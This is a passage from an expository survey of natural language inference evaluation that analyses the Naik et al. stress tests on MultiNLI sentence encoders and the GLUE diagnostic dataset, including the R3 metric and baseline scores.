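The argument that an added tautology leaves the label unchanged applies only to statements. Some MultiNLI premises come from telephone conversations, which include questions and fragments, and adding "and true is true" to one of these doesn't produce a logical conjunction. The label still shouldn't change for these pairs, but that depends on how people read odd sentences, because logic alone doesn't guarantee it.

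### Scores on the edited pairs

All six models turn a sentence into a single vector, but in different ways, which matters for several of the results. Five use a BiLSTM, which produces one vector for each word, and then combine those vectors. Nie and Bansal (2017), in *Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference*, use max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each vector entry across all the words, as does InferSent. The BiLSTM baseline uses mean pooling, which averages the word vectors. Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Refining Raw Sentence Representations for Textual Entailment Recognition via Attention*, got their best results with mean pooling followed by attention to refine the average. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, use both kinds of pooling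 and add a weighted average. The CBOW baseline has no BiLSTM and adds up the word vectors.

These are the scores on the matched sets. The mismatched scores on the edited pairs are all within two points of them.

| Model | Original pairs | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
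| Balazs and colleagues | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| CBOW baseline | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Average | 70.5% | 53.3% | 47.2% | 52.8% | 61.6% |

Nie and Bansal's model, the best on the original pairs, does worst on three of the four tests and almost worst on the other. Even CBOW, which ignores word order, beats it on word overlap, negation and spelling. The comparison is slightly unfair to Nie and Bansal's model because the tests were based on its mistakes. A suite based on InferSent's mistakes might have ranked the models differently.

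The encoder by Chen and colleagues does best on all four tests. Naik and colleagues suggest that its weighted average, which its designers call gated attention, helps it ignore distractions. An LSTM has an input gate, a set of numbers that control how much of each new word enters the network's memory. If *i*<sub>t</sub> is the gate and *h*<sub>t</sub> the BiLSTM's output at word *t*, the weighted average is

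*v* = Σ<sub>t</sub> (‖*i*<sub>t</sub>‖ / Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖*i*<sub>j</sub>‖) *h*<sub>t</sub>,

so a word that barely enters the memory also counts for little in the sentence vector. A network could in principle learn to shut out "true is true" this way. But the plain BiLSTM baseline has no such mechanism and comes within 1.3 points of this encoder on word overlap and within a point on negation. Only on length mismatch is the gap large, at 14 points. The competition entry by Chen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of five separately trained copies, which could make a model more stable by itself.

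### A shift towards "neutral"

Most models predicted "neutral" much more often with the added phrase. The table gives false neutrals as a share of each model's errors on the matched sets.

| Model | Original pairs | Word overlap | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 33.2% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 32.9% | 84.7% | 65.8% |
| Balazs and colleagues | 37.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
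| InferSent | 34.7% | 86.3% | 43.5% |
| BiLSTM baseline | 38.5% | 83.2% | 75.9% |
| CBOW baseline | 33.9% | 74.5% | 54.7% |

These shares understate the shift, because the total number of errors also rose. Per 100 pairs, the encoder by Chen and colleagues gives about 9 false neutrals and 18 other wrong answers on the original data, but about 35 false neutrals and 6 other wrong answers on the word-overlap test. The appended phrase evidently pushed the model towards "neutral", even on pairs it had previously got wrong in some other way.

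The effect on InferSent is even stronger. It wrongly labels about 43 of every 100 pairs "neutral". Only about two-thirds of all pairs have a different gold label, so InferSent labels at most a little over a third of the entailments and contradictions correctly. This is not apparent from its overall score of 50.0%, because a model that always answers "neutral" still gets about a third of all pairs right.

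Naik and colleagues conclude that the models treat similar wording as a strong sign of entailment and fall back on "neutral" when the wording differs. This explanation fits five of the models fairly well, but not Nie and Bansal's, which lost the most accuracy. Its false neutrals rise from about 9 to 23 per 100 pairs, and its other errors rise from about 17 to 30. Nearly half of its additional errors are therefore not false neutrals, and the published shares don't show what kind they are.

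### The word-overlap test lowers overlap

In the error analysis behind the suite, "word overlap" mostly meant that two sentences shared many words and the model wrongly answered "entailment". The test with that name instead lowers the overlap. In the example about the turbulent country, four of the hypothesis's six words also occur in the premise, if "country's" counts as "country". Adding "and true is true" to the end reduces this to four out of ten.

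The name has led to conflicting descriptions. Liu and colleagues write that the test exploits models' sensitivity to high overlap, while Aspillaga and colleagues write that it reduces the similarity between the sentences. *ESNLIR* (2025), which presents a Spanish inference dataset that reuses the tautologies in translation, describes their purpose as creating a word mismatch. The second and third descriptions are correct. The antonym and numerical tests show how models handle sentences that share nearly all their words, and false entailments were the main error on those tests.

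Relying on word overlap could lead a model to predict both "entailment" when overlap is high and "neutral" when it is low, but the added phrase changes several other things as well. Naik and colleagues present each of their tests as isolating a single phenomenon, yet the word-overlap test also makes the hypothesis longer, and length is itself a clue to the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, while a similar share of those with five words or fewer are entailments. Length is a weaker clue in MultiNLI but still informative. Adding four words to the hypothesis would therefore also move a model that had learned this clue towards "neutral".

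A third possible clue is whether the hypothesis contains any words that are not in the premise. Crowd workers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones, and Gururangan and colleagues found similar trends in MultiNLI. Adding "true" to such a hypothesis removes this sign of entailment, because the premise rarely contains the word.

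A different tautology could separate the effect of overlap from that of length. For example, "The country's history has been turbulent and a country is a country" has twice as many words as the original hypothesis, but eight of its twelve words occur in the premise, so the overlap is still two-thirds. If models switched to "neutral" as often on this version as on the "true is true" version, overlap wouldn't be the explanation. Length can't explain everything either, since false neutrals also became more common on the length-mismatch test, which leaves the hypothesis unchanged.

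### Negation without false contradictions

The negation test has the largest effect, with an average loss of about 23 points. It checks whether models answer "contradiction" whenever they find a word like "not", which they may do because crowd workers often used negation to write contradictions. Such models would wrongly label entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions. Naik and colleagues found no more false contradictions on the test than on the original pairs, but false neutrals increased for all six models. They attribute this increase mainly to the other added words, such as "false" and "true", and to the resulting drop in overlap.

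The word-overlap test supports them, because it adds a very similar phrase without a negation. It lowers the models' scores by about 17 points on average, so roughly three-quarters of the loss on the negation test occurs even without "not". The remaining six points could come from the negation, the word "false", or the negation test's phrase being one word longer. This gap ranges from 3.2 points for InferSent to 9.9 for CBOW.

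The word "not" may still pull models towards "contradiction". The fairest comparison is with the word-overlap test rather than the original pairs. On the word-overlap test, errors other than false neutrals, which include false contradictions, became less common for five of the six models. If "and true is true" reduces false contradictions and "and false is not true" leaves them level, then "not" is causing some false contradictions that don't show up in the comparison with the original pairs. The error shares above combine false contradictions with false entailments, so they can't show whether this happens.

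The choice of negation word may also matter. "Not" is common in all kinds of sentences, so it may be a weaker sign of contradiction than "never" or "nothing", which Gururangan and colleagues name as strong signs. A tautology such as "and nothing is never something" would contain both of these words, though people might need a moment to see that it is true.

### Twenty extra words in the premise

The length-mismatch test adds twenty words to a premise that has about 22 on average. Naik and colleagues edited the premise because they suspected that an unwieldy premise had caused the errors in this category. They interpret the results as another effect of lower similarity, but similarity falls only by some measures. In the example, the share of premise words that also occur in the hypothesis falls from four out of ten to four out of thirty, while the share of hypothesis words that also occur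 in the premise stays at four out of six.

Another possibility is that the extra words crowd out the rest of the premise when the encoder compresses it into one vector. With mean pooling, the twenty added words make up nearly half of the average for a premise of typical length. With max pooling, the second "true is true" should add little to the first, because similar words in similar positions produce similar values, so the maximum barely changes. The two BiLSTM models that use mean pooling lose 22.7 and 20.5 points on this test, while InferSent, which uses max pooling, loses only 11.6. But Nie and Bansal's encoder also uses max pooling and loses 26.0, so pooling can't fully explain the differences between models.

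A cross-sentence attention model such as ESIM doesn't have to compress the premise this way and can mostly ignore the extra words. Liu and colleagues found that ESIM scored only 2.5% lower on the length-mismatch test than on the original pairs. This is good evidence that the large losses in 2018 came from the design of sentence encoders, not from long premises as such.

### The objection that nobody writes like this

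The obvious objection to these three tests is that no one would write "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true." The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect sentences to be informative, so a reader may look for a hidden point in an empty statement. The added phrase could then make the task harder for people too, in which case a model's failure would count less against it.

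To check this, Naik and colleagues asked three annotators to label edited pairs. Their labels agreed with the gold label for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs. The corresponding figure for ordinary MultiNLI pairs was 88.7%. Only two of 100 edited samples were ungrammatical, neither because of the tautology. The phrase therefore seems to have little effect on people's labels, while it lowers the models' scores by 17 or 18 points on average. Both sets of edited pairs used "true is true", so the agreement figures are weaker evidence about "false is not true", which takes slightly more thought.

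This answers the complaint that the pairs are unfair, but it doesn't show that the failure matters for any text that people write. The models' training data contained no such phrase, so some of the drop in performance may come from its unfamiliarity. Liu and colleagues found that training ESIM on 100 examples containing the phrase closed more than 90% of the gap. Naik and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't need such training, because people ignore these distractions without practice.

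Both sides have a point, and I think the disagreement is really about what the scores are for.

Tests that append tautologies or misspell words are nearly useless for predicting accuracy on real documents. They are much better evidence of how a model reaches its answers, because a model that understood each sentence would not change its answer from "entailment" to "neutral" because of these edits. The odd wording of the tautologies is hard to avoid. Anything a person would plausibly add to a sentence carries some information and could change the label, so people would need to check every pair in a more natural version of the test.

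### One misspelled word

Misspellings don't face this objection, because people often make them. MultiNLI already contains some, from both the crowd workers and the source texts. For the spelling test, Naik and colleagues picked a random word in each hypothesis and either swapped two adjacent letters, as in "teh", or replaced a letter with its neighbour on an English keyboard, as in "contractimg". One of their examples has the misspelling in the premise instead, so the data may not follow the description exactly. The Spanish version of the test in *ESNLIR* misspells a word in the premise.

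The idea for the misspelling test came from machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, used the same two kinds of error, turning "noise" into "nosie" or "noide". They altered nearly every word, whereas the NLI test makes only one error per sentence pair. Their swaps also left the first and last letters in place and skipped words of fewer than four letters, so they could not produce "teh".

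Even so, that single error lowers the score of Nie and Bansal's encoder by 23.1 points, nearly as much as the twenty extra words in the premise do. InferSent loses 12.0 points, and the other four models lose between 3.2 and 5.4.

An appendix to the stress-test paper breaks down the spelling results by type of error and type of word. The spelling scores in the paper's main table are identical to the appendix's scores for content words, such as nouns and verbs, so they seem to come from a test that misspells only content words rather than words picked at random from the whole hypothesis. This probably makes little difference to the conclusions, because Naik and colleagues found no significant differences between the types.

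### How an unknown word does damage

Take the premise "I have done what you asked" and the hypothesis "I have disobeyed your ordets." A person barely notices the mistake. In a model built on whole-word vectors, it has effects at every stage:

1. The model looks up each word in a fixed list. "Orders" is on the list, with a vector that reflects how people use the word, but "ordets" is not.
2. The model has no access to the letters, so nothing connects "ordets" with "orders". It uses a substitute vector instead. Chen and colleagues and Balazs and colleagues both fill this vector with random numbers.
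3. The BiLSTM processes the sentence in both directions, so the substitute also affects the vectors for the words before and after it.
4. The model combines all these vectors into one sentence vector, which now lacks some of the original meaning and contains some noise.
5. The classifier compares this vector with the premise's vector. Differences caused by the noise look the same to it as differences in meaning, and the answer may change.

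The damage depends on which word is misspelled. The word "disobeyed" makes this pair a contradiction, so misspelling it would remove the most important information in the hypothesis.

The type of pooling affects how far the noise spreads in the fourth step. Suppose one vector entry has the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 for the five words of a sentence, and a misspelling changes the third value from 0.1 to 0.8. The entry in the sentence vector rises from 0.3 to 0.8 with max pooling, but only from 0.2 to 0.34 with mean pooling, which averages the misspelled word with the others. Under max pooling, a single strange word can determine many entries of the sentence vector.

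Character-level input helps earlier, in the second step. Chen and colleagues join a pretrained vector for each whole word to one that a small network computes from its letters. The network's filters respond to sequences of one, three or five letters, and it keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the word. "Orders" contains the three-letter sequences "ord", "rde", "der" and "ers". The misspelling "ordets" loses the pretrained vector but still contains the first two sequences, so filters that respond to them give the same output as before.

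### Letters or averages

Naik and colleagues attribute the small drop for Chen and colleagues' encoder, from 73.7% to 68.3%, to its character-level input. They attribute the small drops for the Balazs encoder and the BiLSTM baseline to mean pooling, and the one for CBOW to summing word vectors, which similarly dilutes a single error. The two models with the largest drops are the only two that rely on max pooling over whole-word vectors.

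The evidence for mean pooling is stronger than the evidence for character-level input. Three models without character-level input lose no more than the one that has it, the encoder by Chen and colleagues. That encoder also uses mean pooling, which might explain its result too. It seems to depend mostly on its whole-word vectors, since removing them lowered its matched competition score by 7.9 points, while removing the character-level part lowered it by only 0.6.

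Access to letters doesn't guarantee robustness to misspellings. One of the translation systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested also computes word vectors from letters with a network of filters. They trained it on clean text and measured its German-to-English translations by BLEU, which scores similarity to a human translation from 0 to 100. Its score fell from 34.8 to 9.3 with swapped letters and to 6.4 with keyboard errors. The network had learned to use the letter sequences of correctly spelled words and had seen no misspelled ones in training. Most words in the test texts contained errors, however, so the result doesn't show how much a single error would affect a translation.

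Belinkov and Bisk also tried averaging the vectors of a word's letters, which gives "noise" and "nosie" the same vector. Their French system scored 34.3 on scrambled words with this method, but only 4.3 on keyboard errors, which introduce a letter that doesn't belong in the word.

Ordinary benchmark scores do not show any of this. Balazs and colleagues trained their encoder ten times with each of four ways of combining word vectors and found no statistically significant differences on MultiNLI. Without character-level input, mean pooling averaged 71.3% and max pooling 70.6%. Running the spelling test on these versions would directly test the averaging explanation, since they differ only in how they combine word vectors. Varying the vector substituted for unknown words would also help. Balazs and colleagues drew its values from between −0.05 and 0.05, so an unknown word in their model has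 a vector close to zero and may act more like a missing word than a wrong one.

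## The GLUE diagnostic dataset

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark of nine English tasks, including MultiNLI. For its diagnostic dataset, they wrote about 1,100 examples by hand and tagged each one with the linguistic phenomena it illustrates. Teams that enter GLUE's public leaderboard also submit their MultiNLI model's answers to these examples, and the GLUE website breaks down the results by phenomenon.

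### From one sentence to two examples

The GLUE team based its list of phenomena loosely on FraCaS, a 1996 test suite. For each phenomenon, they searched news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers for a sentence that could easily illustrate it. They edited the sentence in two ways to make a pair, changing as little as possible, and then labelled the pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise. Hugging Face's *GLUE* page lists 1,104 examples, which is 552 pairs if every pair appears in both directions. The labels are 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction.

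One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird."

When the longer sentence is the premise, the label is neutral. The premise is true of a birdwatcher who has seen hundreds of hummingbirds, all of them flying, and the hypothesis is false of that person. But the premise is also true of someone who has never seen a hummingbird, since that person can't have seen one sitting still, and in this case the hypothesis is true.

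With the sentences swapped, the label is entailment, because anyone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one that wasn't flying. Let *H* be the set of all a person's hummingbird sightings and *R* the subset in which the bird wasn't flying. The longer sentence means that *R* is empty, and the shorter one means that *H* is empty. If *H* is empty, *R* must be too, but *R* can be empty when *H* isn't.

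These labels follow strict logic. In conversation, someone who says they have never seen a hummingbird "not flying" implies that they have seen some hummingbirds, and a reader who takes that implication into account could reasonably answer "contradiction" instead of "neutral".

Both examples in the pair have the same lexical overlap, so a model that uses only overlap gives them the same label and gets at most one right. A model that treats deleted words as a sign of entailment and added words as a sign of neutrality gets both wrong.

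### Four categories

The team sorted 33 phenomena into four broad categories.

| Category | Phenomena | Examples | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 7 | 368 | 41.8% | 31.0% | 27.2% |
| Predicate-argument structure | 12 | 424 | 49.3% | 37.0% | 13.7% |
| Logic | 12 | 364 | 35.4% | 37.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledge | 2 | 284 | 41.9% | 26.4% | 31.7% |

Lexical semantics covers inferences that depend on the meaning of a word. Some resemble the word replacements in Breaking NLI, but others concern what a verb or adverb implies about the rest of the sentence. "I recognize that X" and "I did not recognize that X" both entail X, but "I believe that X" does not. "I barely finished" entails "I finished", while "I almost finished" contradicts "I finished".

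Predicate-argument structure concerns how the parts of a sentence fit together. "Jake broke the vase" entails "The vase broke" but not "Jake broke." Someone who is a violinist and an old surgeon is also an old violinist, but someone who is a violinist and a skilled surgeon may not be a skilled violinist. This category also includes passives, pronouns and omitted words that the reader has to fill in.

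Logic covers negation, "and", "or", "if", quantifiers, numbers and time. Knowledge covers inferences that depend on facts beyond the sentences. For example, great hikes around Mount Fuji are great hikes in Japan, but not in Nepal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that every inference needs some background knowledge, and that people could reasonably draw the category boundaries differently.

The GLUE diagnostic dataset covers far more linguistic phenomena than the stress tests, none of which checks whether a model can handle passive sentences, pronouns or the word "or".

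### Precautions against shortcuts

The high overlap within each pair is deliberate. The team also tried to make several pairs with different labels from the same source sentence. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in a survey of diagnostic datasets, reproduce one of these groups, in which every sentence is about having "a set of principles to live by":

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
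| Everyone has one | Someone has one | Entailment |
| Someone has one | Everyone has one | Neutral |
| Everyone has one | No one has one | Contradiction |
| No one has one | Everyone has one | Contradiction |
| Everyone has one | Susan doesn't have one | Contradiction |

A model that answers "contradiction" whenever one word changes would do very well on the antonym stress test but would get the first two examples here wrong. The dataset labels the source of these five examples "Artificial", so the team evidently wrote some sentences instead of finding them.

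The GLUE team checked the diagnostic set for the kind of word cues that Gururangan and colleagues had found in SNLI and MultiNLI. They trained one classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI and another on only those from MultiNLI. The SNLI classifier scored 32.7% on the diagnostic set and the MultiNLI classifier 36.4%, far below what the same method had achieved on SNLI and MultiNLI themselves.

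Wang and colleagues conclude that their data has no such artifacts. The result shows only that the habits of the crowd workers who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI don't predict the diagnostic set's labels. The GLUE team may have had habits of their own, but finding those would require training a classifier on the diagnostic set itself, which is small for that purpose. A hypothesis-only classifier also can't detect cues that depend on both sentences, such as which is longer.

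### How R3 works

Always answering "entailment" would get 42% of the examples right, so plain accuracy would favour models that overuse that label. Wang and colleagues therefore use R3, a correlation between predicted and gold labels for three classes, which Jan Gorodkin proposed in 2004. For *N* examples, let *c* be the number of correct answers, *t*<sub>k</sub> the number of examples with gold label *k*, and *p*<sub>k</sub> the number of times that the model gave label *k*. Then

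R3 = (*N* · *c* − Σ<sub>k</sub> *t*<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>) / √[(*N*² − Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>²)(*N*² − Σ<sub>k</sub> *t*<sub>k</sub>²)].

A model that assigned each label *p*<sub>k</sub> times without regard to the sentences would get Σ *t*<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> / *N* answers right on average. The numerator measures how far the actual number of correct answers exceeds this average. The denominator scales the result so that perfect answers score 1.

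Suppose a model gives these answers to 100 examples with the diagnostic set's mix of labels:

| Gold label | Answered "entailment" | Answered "neutral" | Answered "contradiction" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 30 | 8 | 4 | 42 |
| Neutral | 16 | 14 | 5 | 35 |
| Contradiction | 8 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Total | 54 | 27 | 19 | 100 |

The model gets 30 + 14 + 10 = 54 answers right. The calculation is then:

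1. *N* · *c* = 100 × 54 = 5,400.
2. Σ *t*<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> = 42 × 54 + 35 × 27 + 23 × 19 = 3,650, so the numerator is 1,750.
3. Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>² = 4,006 and Σ *t*<sub>k</sub>² = 3,518, so the denominator is √(5,994 × 6,482), or about 6,233.
4. R3 = 1,750 / 6,233, or about 0.28.

A model that always answers "entailment" gets 42 of 100 examples right, so its accuracy is 42%. But Σ *t*<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> is 42 × 100 = 4,200, the same as *N* · *c*, so the numerator is 0. The denominator is also 0 because the model used only one label, so the fraction is undefined and R3 is set to 0 by convention.

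R3 is negative when a model gets fewer answers right than it would by assigning its labels at random in the same proportions. The R3 scores below are multiplied by 100, as in the GLUE paper.

### Baseline scores

The GLUE team's basic model is a BiLSTM sentence encoder with GloVe word vectors and max pooling. They also tested versions that add attention between the two sentences, and versions that use pretrained word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence, taken from either a language model (ELMo) or a translation system (CoVe). They trained some models separately for each GLUE task and others on all nine tasks together. They also tested existing sentence encoders, such as InferSent and GenSen, training only new classifiers on top of them.

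| Model | MultiNLI, matched | Diagnostic set | Lexical semantics | Structure | Logic | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.3% | 21 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| BiLSTM + ELMo | 72.9% | 20 | 20 | 21 | 14 | 17 |
| BiLSTM + attention | 74.2% | 25 | 24 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| BiLSTM + attention + ELMo | 76.9% | 28 | 30 | 35 | 23 | 14 |
| BiLSTM + attention + ELMo, all tasks together | 74.1% | 22 | 18 | 26 | 13 | 19 |
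| GenSen | 71.4% | 20 | 28 | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| InferSent | 66.1% | 18 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| CBOW | 56.0% | 9 | 6 | 13 | 5 | 10 |

The best score is 28, the same as in the worked example, so that model's accuracy was probably a little over half.

For comparison, six NLP researchers labelled 50 of the pairs in both directions, or 100 examples in all. Their R3 scores averaged 80, and they agreed with each other fairly well (Fleiss' kappa 0.73). If they used each of the three labels about as often as it appears in the gold data, a score of 80 corresponds to about 87% accuracy. With only 100 examples, the human score could be off by several points in either direction, but that is small compared with the gap of 52 points.

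Differences between the models are much less certain, because chance alone can move a score by four or five points even with all 1,104 examples. Wang and colleagues argue that attention matters especially for generalisation in NLI, because it affects the diagnostic scores more than ELMo or CoVe does. Adding attention raises the score by 3 to 8 points in the models trained on one task at a time, but changes it by between −2 and +1 in the models trained on all tasks together, so the argument applies at most to single-task training.

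The diagnostic set and the main benchmark can also rank models differently. With attention and ELMo, the jointly trained model has the best average across the nine GLUE tasks, 70.0 against 66.5 for its single-task counterpart, but it scores 22 on the diagnostic set, compared with 28 for the single-task model. Training on the other tasks probably interfered with what the jointly trained model learned from MultiNLI, where its accuracy is also lower.

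### Scores by phenomenon

The GLUE paper gives separate scores for six of the 33 phenomena. All the BiLSTM models in this table had single-task training.

| Model | Universal quantifiers | Morphological negation | Double negation | Coreference | Restrictivity | Downward monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70 | 53 | 4 | 21 | −15 | 12 |
| + ELMo | 70 | 20 | 42 | 33 | −26 | −3 |
| + CoVe | 71 | 47 | −1 | 33 | −15 | 8 |
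| + attention | 50 | 47 | 21 | 38 | −8 | −3 |
| + attention + ELMo | 85 | 20 | 42 | 33 | −26 | −3 |
| + attention + CoVe | 77 | 50 | 1 | 18 | −1 | 12 |
| GenSen | 78 | 57 | 2 | 21 | −15 | 12 |
| InferSent | 77 | 50 | −20 | 15 | −15 | −9 |
| CBOW | 3 | 0 | 13 | 28 | −15 | −11 |

Sixteen of the team's seventeen models score at least 50 on universal quantifiers, but a model can often infer the label from a single word. In one pair, one sentence offers sympathy to "all those affected by this accident" and the other to "a victim who was affected". The label is entailment when the sentence with "all" is the premise and neutral when it is the hypothesis. A model can get both right by checking which sentence contains "all", without learning what the word means. CBOW may have missed this cue because averaging word vectors dilutes the effect of any single word.

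**Morphological negation.** These examples use words such as "disagree" and "unaffordable". Wang and colleagues believe that word cues often help here too.

**Double negation.** Scores range from −20 to 42. ELMo helps in all four comparisons that the baselines allow, but the benefit varies widely, raising the basic model from 4 to 42 with single-task training and only from −8 to 2 with joint training. The team also credits CoVe with some benefit, although it lowers the score in both single-task comparisons.

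**Restrictivity** is whether a modifier picks out some members of a group (restrictive) or only comments on the group (non-restrictive). "I finished all of my homework due today" doesn't entail "I finished all of my homework", because more may be due tomorrow. "I got rid of all those pesky bedbugs" does entail "I got rid of all those bedbugs", because "pesky" describes all of them.

Fourteen of the seventeen models have negative scores on restrictivity, which suggests a systematic mistake. A model that treated deleted words as a sign of entailment would make such a mistake. This rule gives the right answer for the bedbug example but the wrong one for the homework example. It also fails when the two homework sentences are swapped, because finishing all of one's homework entails finishing the part due today, even though the hypothesis is longer.

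### Inferences in the wrong direction

The last column of the table concerns monotonicity, which is about whether a true sentence stays true when a more general or more specific term replaces another. Replacing the term after "I have a" with a more general one keeps the sentence true, so that position is called upward monotone. The position after "I have no" is downward monotone, because a more specific term keeps the sentence true there.

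| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Label if deletion means entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a pet squirrel | I have a pet | Entailment | Entailment |
| I have no pet squirrels | I have no pets | Neutral | Entailment |
| I have no pet squirrels | I have no happy pet squirrels | Entailment | Neutral |

The GLUE team found the errors shown in the last two rows when they examined their attention models' predictions. The models had learned to treat deleting a word or replacing it with a more general one as a sign of entailment, even in downward monotone contexts, where entailment runs in the opposite direction. McCoy and Linzen had independently found that NLI models tend to predict "entailment" when the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. The crowd workers' writing habits would encourage this tendency.

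Attention may make the error more likely because it lets a model match each word of "I have no pets" with a word in "I have no pet squirrels", and when every word has a match, the first sentence usually does follow from the second.

The scores are weak evidence that attention causes the errors on downward monotone examples. The six models with attention average about 3 on these examples and the six matching models without it average 7.5, but one model with attention and CoVe scores 12, as high as any of the seventeen. The team's reading of individual predictions is better evidence because it shows what kind of mistake the models made.

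The direction of entailment is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues mistakenly write in their appendix that "pet" entails "pet squirrel", although they correctly explain elsewhere that "dog" entails "animal" and not the reverse.

### What the scores can't support

The set has few examples of most phenomena. The logic category has 364 examples for twelve phenomena, about thirty each, or slightly more if some examples have several logic tags. For a model that gets about half of thirty examples right, chance can move R3 by nearly 30 points in either direction. Most differences in the table of phenomena are smaller than that.

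Repeated scores are another sign of small groups. Eight of the seventeen models score exactly −15 on restrictivity. The single-task ELMo models with and without attention match on five of the six phenomena, although their overall scores differ by eight points. Either the groups are so small that different models easily get the same score, or someone copied part of a row by mistake.

Overlapping tags make it harder to identify the cause of an error. Some examples belong to more than one of the four categories, so the category counts add up to 1,440, at least 336 more than the number of examples. In one pair, one sentence says that the timing of a meeting "has not been set" and the other says that it "has not been considered". The pair has the tags Lexical Entailment and Downward Monotone. A model could get it wrong by missing that setting a time involves considering it, or by capturing that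 relation but drawing the inference in the wrong direction.

Some examples also lack tags that apply to them. The hummingbird pair depends on a downward monotone context, because "never seen" reverses the direction of the inference, but its only tags are Quantifiers and Double Negation. The team deliberately left out many monotonicity tags because monotonicity applies to so many pairs that the category would have been meaningless. The Downward Monotone score therefore covers only some of the downward monotone inferences in the set.

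Comparing a model's scores across categories is misleading. The best baseline scores 35 on structure and 23 on logic, but this doesn't show that it handles structure better. The team chose the examples by hand, and easier logic examples would have raised the logic score. The label mix also varies by category. Contradictions make up 13.7% of the structure examples and 31.7% of the knowledge examples.

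Wang and colleagues recommend comparing different models on the same category. They describe the set as a tool for analyzing errors, comparing models qualitatively and developing adversarial examples, "not as a benchmark". They add that NLI has no natural distribution of inputs, so they don't expect the overall score to predict how well a model will do in an application. Still, a public website shows the overall score, which makes it tempting to rank models by it.

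### Whose dollar, and how good are the labels?

As in SNLI, the labels depend on whether two sentences are taken to describe the same thing. AL Jallad and colleagues quote the GLUE team's rule, which is more complicated than SNLI's single-scene convention. It treats two noun phrases with the same description, such as "the dog", as referring to the same thing. It treats two verbs as referring to the same event only if their main participants match, unless something else in the sentences identifies the event.

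For example, "John gave Gary a dollar reluctantly" contradicts "John gave Gary a dollar enthusiastically", because the giver, the receiver and the dollar are the same. "John gave Gary a dollar" and "Gary gave John a dollar" may describe two successive events, because the roles are reversed. Without further information, the rule seems to make this pair neutral, while SNLI's convention would make it a contradiction. A model that learned to assume a single event during training could lose points here even if it understood both sentences.

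The GLUE team's guidelines call this rule imperfect and suggest that anyone who disagrees with it merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label. This works because the disputes are nearly always about which of those two labels applies. For example, neither sentence entails the other, whether or not John's dollar is the same as Gary's.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of the labels. The six researchers labelled only about 9% of the examples, and by the estimate above each disagreed with the gold label about one time in eight. Some of these disagreements must be the researchers' mistakes, but others may be due to doubtful labels.

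RTE, an entailment dataset that is also one of the GLUE tasks, gives some reason for concern about the diagnostic set. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists RTE examples whose labels appear to be wrong or at least highly misleading, and others whose premise doesn't contain enough information to entail the hypothesis. These examples are little evidence of how common such errors are, and the GLUE team wrote the diagnostic set separately, so its error rate could be quite different.

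### Two labels in SuperGLUE

A year after GLUE, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced most of GLUE's tasks with harder ones but kept the diagnostic set, because it was still difficult for the best models. *SuperGLUE* merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment" because it does not include MultiNLI. Teams now run the model they trained on RTE, which has only two labels, on the diagnostic examples. The merger also settles most disputes about whether two sentences describe the same event.

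A model that always answered "not entailment" would now get about 58% of the examples right. SuperGLUE therefore uses the Matthews correlation, the two-class version of R3, which gives such a model a score of 0.

Crowd workers provided a new human score. They first practised on RTE examples with the correct answers available, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 100 randomly chosen diagnostic examples. Their majority answers were 88% accurate, with a Matthews correlation of 77 on the same scale as above. The researchers' score was close, at 80, but it came from a different sample and a different number of labels. It also averaged individual results, while the crowd workers' score used majority votes, which tend to be more accurate than single answers.

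Scores from the two versions aren't comparable for models either. Besides merging the labels, SuperGLUE changed the training data from MultiNLI's 393,000 examples to RTE's 2,500. BERT's score on the diagnostic set rose from 23 to 38 when it was trained on MultiNLI before RTE. A low score on the SuperGLUE version may therefore mean that a model had too little training on the task, not that it can't handle the phenomena.

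### Versions in other languages

*RussianSuperGLUE* (2020) includes LiDiRus, a Russian translation of the two-label version. Professional translators and linguists worked on it to ensure that each example still illustrates the intended phenomenon, which can be hard. For example, Russian normally uses "not" together with "never", so even the shorter hummingbird sentence needs two negative words for its one logical negation.

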